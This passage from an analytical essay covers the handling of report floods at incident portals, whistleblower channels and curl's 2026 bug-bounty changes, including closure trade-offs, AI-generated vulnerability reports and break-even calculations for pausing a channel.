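and the agency knows where almost all the trouble lies. It can ask the platform for its records of consent and leave the individual senders alone. Deleting 45% of the platform's comments at random would be a mistake, because most of the deleted comments could be genuine. Only the ones whose supposed senders deny writing them should go.

### Investigating reports instead of counting them

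An estimate of the share of fabricated comments in a docket is useful mainly if someone intends to cite the totals. An incident portal has less reason to count reports, since a single report with a saved conversation may be enough to establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. The operator should publish the number of confirmed incidents and keep the number of reports separate, so that nobody uses it to measure danger.

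Reports can be investigated only if the form asks for details that a reviewer can check against outside sources, such as the product and version, the date and time, a link to the conversation, and the number of any police or hospital record. A language model can invent all of these, so a completed form proves nothing until someone checks at least one. The developer's logs can often show whether a conversation took place, but looking it up may reveal to the company who complained, so the portal's operators should get the sender's permission first.

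Long forms are unsuitable for emergencies. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting a developer send a simple notice while still dealing with an incident, and a fuller report afterwards or when officials ask for it. They also point out that the state laws require little more than a date and a summary, and that agencies will need investigative powers to get the rest. The Commission does not have to wait for reports. By November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

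Grouping duplicates saves the most time. If 2,000 reports arrive and a full investigation takes 40 minutes, investigating every report would take more than 1,300 hours. But if the reports describe only 60 separate events, a reviewer can check one detail in three reports from each group. At five minutes per check, this takes 15 hours. If 12 events pass, investigating them takes another eight hours. Similar wording, measured by the methods described earlier, helps to find the groups, but the reviewer should define each group by the event, not the text. Under AI Incident Database guidance, contributors who are unsure which incident a report belongs to should keep the report and ask an editor instead of guessing.

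An attacker who knows about grouping could bury a true report by sending many false ones about the same event. The three reports the reviewer checks should therefore include the best-documented one and some chosen at random. One false report should not close the whole group, and a new report with better evidence should reopen a closed group.

### Insiders and identity checks

These defenses work better when reporters can be identified, but requiring names deters some of the people with the most to tell. Suppose 20 employees know that their company has hidden a dangerous failure, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it anonymously. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If having to give a name cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. There would be fewer false reports to review, but the failure would probably go unreported.

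The fear is reasonable, because legal protection is often incomplete. People who used the EU's whistleblower tool when it opened in November 2025 had no protection under the AI Act against retaliation until August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. California's law protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover contractors or an engineer on another team who happens to see something. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

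Leaving the name off a report may not hide its author. If it describes a meeting that only four people attended, the company can guess who wrote it. Staff should remove such details before discussing the report with the company, and as few staff as possible should see the original.

The EU's division between an anonymous route for insiders and a named route for everyone else is a sensible model. It can keep a flood of public complaints from delaying insiders' reports, but only if different people handle each route.

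An anonymous portal cannot easily confirm that a sender works for an AI company, so someone who wanted to flood the insiders' route could falsely claim to. Staff can use the secure inbox to test the claim by asking about internal project names, the layout of a document or who approved a decision, and then comparing the answers with other evidence. An AI agent can answer such questions fluently, but it has to guess at facts that only an employee would know. A genuine insider may not know every answer either, and may refuse questions whose answers would identify them, so failing to answer should lower a report's priority without closing the report.

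A trusted intermediary, such as a lawyer, a union or a whistleblower charity, could check a person's employment contract, then pass on the report and confirm that the sender is a real employee without giving their name. The portal can limit how many reports it accepts from each intermediary at once and check a sample of them, which is far easier than judging thousands of unknown senders. The person still has to trust the intermediary with their identity, so the direct anonymous route should stay open for those who won't.

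## Deciding whether to close, narrow or reopen a channel

An operator whose reviewers cannot keep up may have to stop accepting some or all submissions. The best-documented case is curl. Between January and October 2026, its maintainers stopped paying for reports, changed platforms twice, closed the channel for a month and moved most reports into public view. Nearly all the reports were false at the start, but by the end most described real problems, usually minor ones, and there were too many to handle.

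### Why curl stopped paying

Curl opened its bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By January 2026, researchers had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The share of reports confirmed as genuine used to be above 15%, but it fell below 5% in 2025.

Stenberg blamed AI slop, but he also thought that reports from people had got worse, perhaps because AI had misled some of them too. Many senders argued at length that their finding was critical, then did nothing to help fix it. He hoped that ending the rewards would remove the incentive to invent flaws. Six months earlier, in *Death by a thousand slops*, he had expected curl to lose some highly skilled researchers if it took this step, and had doubted that it would stop the flood completely, since some senders were not motivated by money.

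People kept suggesting an entry fee instead. Stenberg had called this hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and by January he had practical objections too. Curl would have to take payments from many countries and handle refunds and disputed charges, which would give the same few people more work. A fee would also turn away some people who had found real flaws. He did not rule out a fee later. Most of these objections also apply to a refundable deposit, because somebody has to hold the money and return it.

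On 31 January, curl stopped paying rewards and, to make the change obvious, left HackerOne. It asked people to report through GitHub, which hosts its code. Reports fell sharply in February, but GitHub's system emailed the full text of confidential reports. The team also could not publish rejected reports there or discuss a report without the sender seeing. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. Because the rewards and the platform had changed together, nobody can tell which change caused February's drop. Stenberg wondered whether some senders hadn't found the new address yet.

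### Better reports and a month's closure

The reports changed greatly from March. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by late April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed had recovered to 15–16%. AI slop had almost disappeared, and many of the reports that did not describe vulnerabilities still described ordinary bugs.

This was good for curl's users but harder on its maintainers. Reviewers can close a report once they establish that it is false, but a genuine one needs a fix, a search for the version that introduced the flaw, and a public advisory. In *The pressure*, a post from May, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his working days on reports and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

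| Period | Reports received | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day | Twelve awaiting release |
| July 2026 | Closed | – |
| First week of August 2026 | Seven | One |
| Mid-October 2026 | About ten a day | Thirteen awaiting release |

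On 15 June, curl announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). The public tracker for ordinary bugs stayed open, and the team postponed its next release by two weeks to leave time for a rush of reports in August.

Curl also had an obligation to CVE, the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It assigns its own CVE entries, and the rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg told the organisers that the body above curl in the CVE system could issue an entry in an emergency, but this was never needed.

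*What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the closure as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to neglected work. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. He did not know whether attackers had gained anything from the closure, but said he would be surprised if they had.

Reopening did not bring a rush of reports. The first arrived 30 minutes after reopening, but only six more followed that week, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 8 August 2026. The next week was quiet too. At June's rate, a month's closure should have held back about 30 reports. Most of the people who would have sent them apparently gave up, lost interest or never looked for flaws. A general summer lull is a less likely explanation, because Stenberg belonged to other security teams where reports had barely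 slowed in July.

### A severe flaw and another flood

On 15 September, six weeks after reopening, curl received a report of one of its worst vulnerabilities in years. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that when curl was uploading a file, a malicious server could trick it into using memory it had already released. In the worst case, the server could run its own code on the user's machine. That attack required so many unlikely conditions that a crash was more probable, so curl rated the flaw "high" instead of "critical".

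Curl had published only two other flaws with that rating since 2021, the latest in October 2023, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The team confirmed the report within hours, shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six, and shipped the fix on 14 October. If curl had closed its reporting channel in September instead of July, there would have been no official way to submit this report. The report also came with no prospect of a reward, so ending the bounty had not driven away everyone who could find a serious flaw.

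The volume rose again in mid-October, when curl received about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 24 October 2026. At his 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, that is 15 to 120 hours of work a day. Slides for his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), give an example of how little such a flood can cost to produce. An AI scan of one company's software cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would have cost $128,000 to review at half an hour each.

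From 26 October, curl asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public on GitHub. High and critical ones would stay private on HackerOne, where anyone unsure of the severity could still start. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledged that each report would take just as much work, but he hoped more people would share it. Anyone can now comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability and how serious it is. As with the similar proposal at Node.js, attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw. Stenberg was less worried that someone would post a severe flaw in public by mistake, because senders almost never understate their findings.

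The curl team had considered dismissing all low-severity flaws. But people can appeal to the CVE programme, and if curl refuses a CVE entry for a real vulnerability, someone else will issue one. Even a justified refusal can take months to settle. After curl rejected one report, its sender appealed to MITRE, which handles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026 before agreeing with the rejection.

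Other people told Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. He replied in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months and every one involved AI to some extent. A rule against AI would therefore have closed the channel in practice. The reports were typically accurate, though far too long, and refusing them would have left users exposed to flaws someone had already reported. Some maintainers also sell support for curl, so they have a contractual duty to keep it secure.

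Accurate reports can still be a poor use of reviewers' time. In November, after curl had asked to join the programme, Anthropic's scanner sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five, or 11%, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. By then curl had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so part of the fall in the confirmed share from 15% to 11% may reflect the new standard.

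### What improved the reports

Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January, and the reports improved only weeks later. When someone on Mastodon asked what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", but either change could explain the improvement.

There is good evidence that the AI tools mattered. According to Stenberg's weekly e-mail of 13 December 2025, curl had three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication while it was still paying bounties, and researchers had found all three with AI tools. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend as curl. It is very unlikely that all of those projects ended a bounty that winter, so the end of curl's bounty probably doesn't fully explain the trend.

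The evidence on rewards is less clear. Stenberg suspected they were a large part of the problem. But according to HackerOne's figures, reports to curl rose sharply in the year before its bounty ended, while volumes at Ruby, Node, Rails and similar projects stayed flat or fell slightly. Those projects paid rewards too, so money alone cannot have caused curl's flood. Curl's fame may have attracted people who would not have thought of the others. Node.js later had its own surge, starting in mid-December.

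Google's open-source bounty offers a rough contrast, since it kept paying $100 to $31,337 per flaw through the spring and summer of 2026. In October, Google still described the vast majority of the program's automated submissions as invalid. If better tools were enough to get rid of bad reports, the reports Google received should have improved too. However, Google published no figures, and some of the reports it rejected may have described real bugs that didn't qualify.

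Most plausibly, better tools produced the good reports and ending rewards removed some of the bad ones, but we can't tell from curl's record how much each contributed. An operator with many products could find out by ending rewards for a randomly chosen half of them, although some senders would move to the products that still paid, which would exaggerate the difference. Ending rewards did not keep curl's report volume down, and within three months it had doubled.

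### What other programmes closed

The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded scheme that HackerOne ran from 2013, paused new submissions on 27 March 2026. It paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and published, so a false report could not earn a reward. HackerOne (2026) explained that it paused the scheme because AI was helping people find real flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The scheme had given 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, a split better suited to a time when flaws were hard to find.

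HackerOne kept reviewing and paying claims it had already received and still offered qualifying projects free use of its platform, but gave no date for resuming. Node.js lost its rewards as a result. It promised in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that reporting and response times would stay the same, and that it would reconsider the pause if it found a sponsor. The scheme had also funded curl's rewards, so curl would have lost that money eight weeks later anyway.

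Google tried a narrower step first. In March 2026 it began asking for stronger proof with some open-source reports, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). This did not prevent the suspension in October, perhaps because proof is no longer hard to produce. Stenberg notes that a working demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of a report and now takes a prompt or two.

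The suspension covers flaws in the code of Google's open-source products, such as the programming language Go. Poireault explains that Google still accepts reports about its supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the code) and that the pause doesn't affect reports from before 1 October. Researchers can report some flaws that affect Google Cloud to a separate programme. According to Markovic, Google also directed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, though not necessarily a reopening.

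SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google lowered rewards for Chrome, raised them for Android, and now prioritizes the kinds of Android flaw that are harder for AI tools to detect. This may reduce the flood of reports without closing either program, but Google will have to revise which flaws it prioritizes as the tools improve.

### What closing costs

The most obvious harm in turning away reports is that a finding may arrive late or never. An attacker can run the same AI tools as an honest researcher, so turning away the researcher's report doesn't slow the attacker down.

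A researcher who finds the channel closed can also publish the flaw or sell it. There is no sign that curl's closure led anyone to do either, but a sale would be secret, so the lack of signs is weak evidence that none took place. The risk is probably higher where findings are worth more. Someone with a universal jailbreak, for which OpenAI pays up to $50,000, has more reason to look for another buyer than someone who expected no payment from curl.

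Partial closures tend to exclude newcomers. Stenberg writes that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never reported to it before. A channel that stays open only to known researchers would lose most of its senders, and possibly many of its genuine reports. Curl's exception for paying customers let companies keep reporting, but not students or hobbyists.

Closing can also damage trust, although it doesn't seem to have hurt curl. Stenberg could not recall any negative comments about the July closure. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, so he concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may just not have noticed. People are likely to sympathise with exhausted volunteers, but a company that stopped accepting safety reports about an AI product it was still selling could expect suspicion. It should at least publish its reasons, a reopening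 date and an emergency contact.

Some channels should stay open whatever the volume, such as anonymous routes for insiders and the channels EU law requires for reporting illegal content. Pausing a public vote or a set of thumbs ratings does little harm, because no single vote contains a new finding. The operator can keep collecting votes without counting them until the checks are finished, so nobody has to vote again, although the ranking goes out of date in the meantime.

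### A break-even calculation

Suppose n reports would arrive while a channel was closed, and b of them would simply come back after it reopened. Each takes h hours to review, and a share p is genuine. If q is the chance that turning away a genuine report leads to harm, and L is the size of that harm measured in hours of reviewers' work, closing is worthwhile when

(n − b)h > npqL

The left side is the time saved, and the right side is the expected harm. If no reports come back, the condition becomes

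h/p > qL

The number of reports has dropped out. What matters is whether finding one genuine flaw takes more work than losing it would cost.

Curl's July closure illustrates the trade-off, though several of the inputs are guesses. If one report arrived each day and took six hours to handle, closing saved about 180 hours. At a 15% confirmed rate, it also turned away four or five genuine reports, so it was worthwhile if losing each one did less harm, on average, than losing 40 hours of work. At the 5% rate of 2025, that limit would have been 120 hours. Closing is therefore easier to justify when few reports are genuine than when there are many reports.

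An average obscures the harm from rare, severe flaws. Suppose delaying the minor ones does harm equal to only five hours of work each, or about 22 hours in total, which leaves 158 of the 180 hours. Curl has had three high-severity flaws since 2021, or roughly one every two years, so closing for a month has about a one in 24 chance of delaying such a report. Closing would then be worthwhile only if the expected harm from that delay were below 158 × 24, or about 3,800 hours, which is $380,000 at $100 an hour. If attackers had a 10% chance of exploiting the flaw during the extra month, a successful attack would have to do less than $3.8 million of damage.

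Curl is so widely used that the damage could easily be greater, but its users would bear that damage, whereas a handful of maintainers spent the 180 hours. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $18,000 a month, which is very little for the companies that depend on curl. Paying for more reviewers is the cheapest way for them to keep the channel open. An exhausted team's time may also be worth far more than $100 an hour, since a maintainer who quits takes years of experience with them.

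Narrowing the channel is usually better than closing it. Over 90% of curl's reports quickly turn out to be below high severity. If the team spent ten minutes sorting each of the 30 reports and fully reviewed only the three most serious, it would need 23 hours, save 157, and catch nearly all the severe flaws. Compared with closing the channel, narrowing it is worth the 23 hours if delaying a severe report would do expected harm equivalent to more than about 550 hours of the team's time, or $55,000. The reviewers have to do the sorting themselves, because senders would soon learn to call every flaw severe.

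### Partial steps, from easiest to hardest to reverse

The order below is a judgement, based on what would remain after the operator changed the rule back.

| Step | How to reverse it | What may not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Announce slower replies and read the most dangerous claims first | Stop doing it | Very little |
| Limit how many open submissions each person can have | Change a setting | Extra findings that people didn't keep |
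| Require a reproducer and a short summary in the sender's own words | Change the form | Flaws that senders couldn't demonstrate |
| Require a minimum reputation, or an invitation | Lower the minimum | Newcomers who gave up |
| Close until a fixed date, with an emergency route | Wait for the date | Reports that nobody sends again |
| Move to another platform | Move back | Weeks of confusion and some lost records |
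| End rewards | Find the money and announce it | Researchers who now work on other programmes |
| Handle minor reports in public | Make new reports private | Secrecy of every flaw already posted |
| Close without a date | Rebuild the team and tell everyone | Trust, and the habit of reporting |

Curl used the second step in October, when it limited each contributor to two open proposed code changes at once. The limit applies whether or not contributors use AI, so nobody has to guess which changes AI wrote.

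The steps that are easiest to reverse are not always strong enough. A limit per person does little when accounts are free, and a team that receives five times as many reports as it can review may have to close the channel immediately for a fixed period. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the step that is easiest to reverse and change one thing at a time, recording the number of reports, the hours spent and the confirmed rate for a few weeks before and after each change. Curl's February data would have been much more informative if the project had ended rewards a month before moving to GitHub.

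### When to reopen

The operator should reopen a channel at once, at least for severe reports, after events such as attacks on the product, publication of a flaw that its finder had tried to report, or attempts by several people to reach staff privately about the same problem. A fixed review date is also useful because it forces the operator to decide again.

Without such an emergency, the operator needs to know whether the reviewers can now handle the reports that will arrive. The backlog should be gone, and reviewing the expected reports should take comfortably fewer hours than the reviewers have available. A recovery in the confirmed rate is not enough, because good reports can also overwhelm reviewers, as they did curl's maintainers in the spring. Report volume at other projects can give an early indication, but one project can differ greatly from the rest, as curl did when it had a quiet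 August while reports elsewhere had barely slowed.

An operator can't measure the quality of new reports while a channel is closed, so they have to open it briefly. Curl's first week in August was too small a test. One of its seven reports proved genuine, but there would have been a 30% chance of at least one even if the true rate had still been 5%. A sample of 40 is more informative, because five or more will prove genuine only about 5% of the time if the rate is still 5%, but about 74% of the time if it is 15%. The operator should accept reports for a week and choose the 40 at random, because automated senders can fill the first 40 places within minutes. A reviewer should see any report that claims immediate danger straight away, even if it isn't in the sample.
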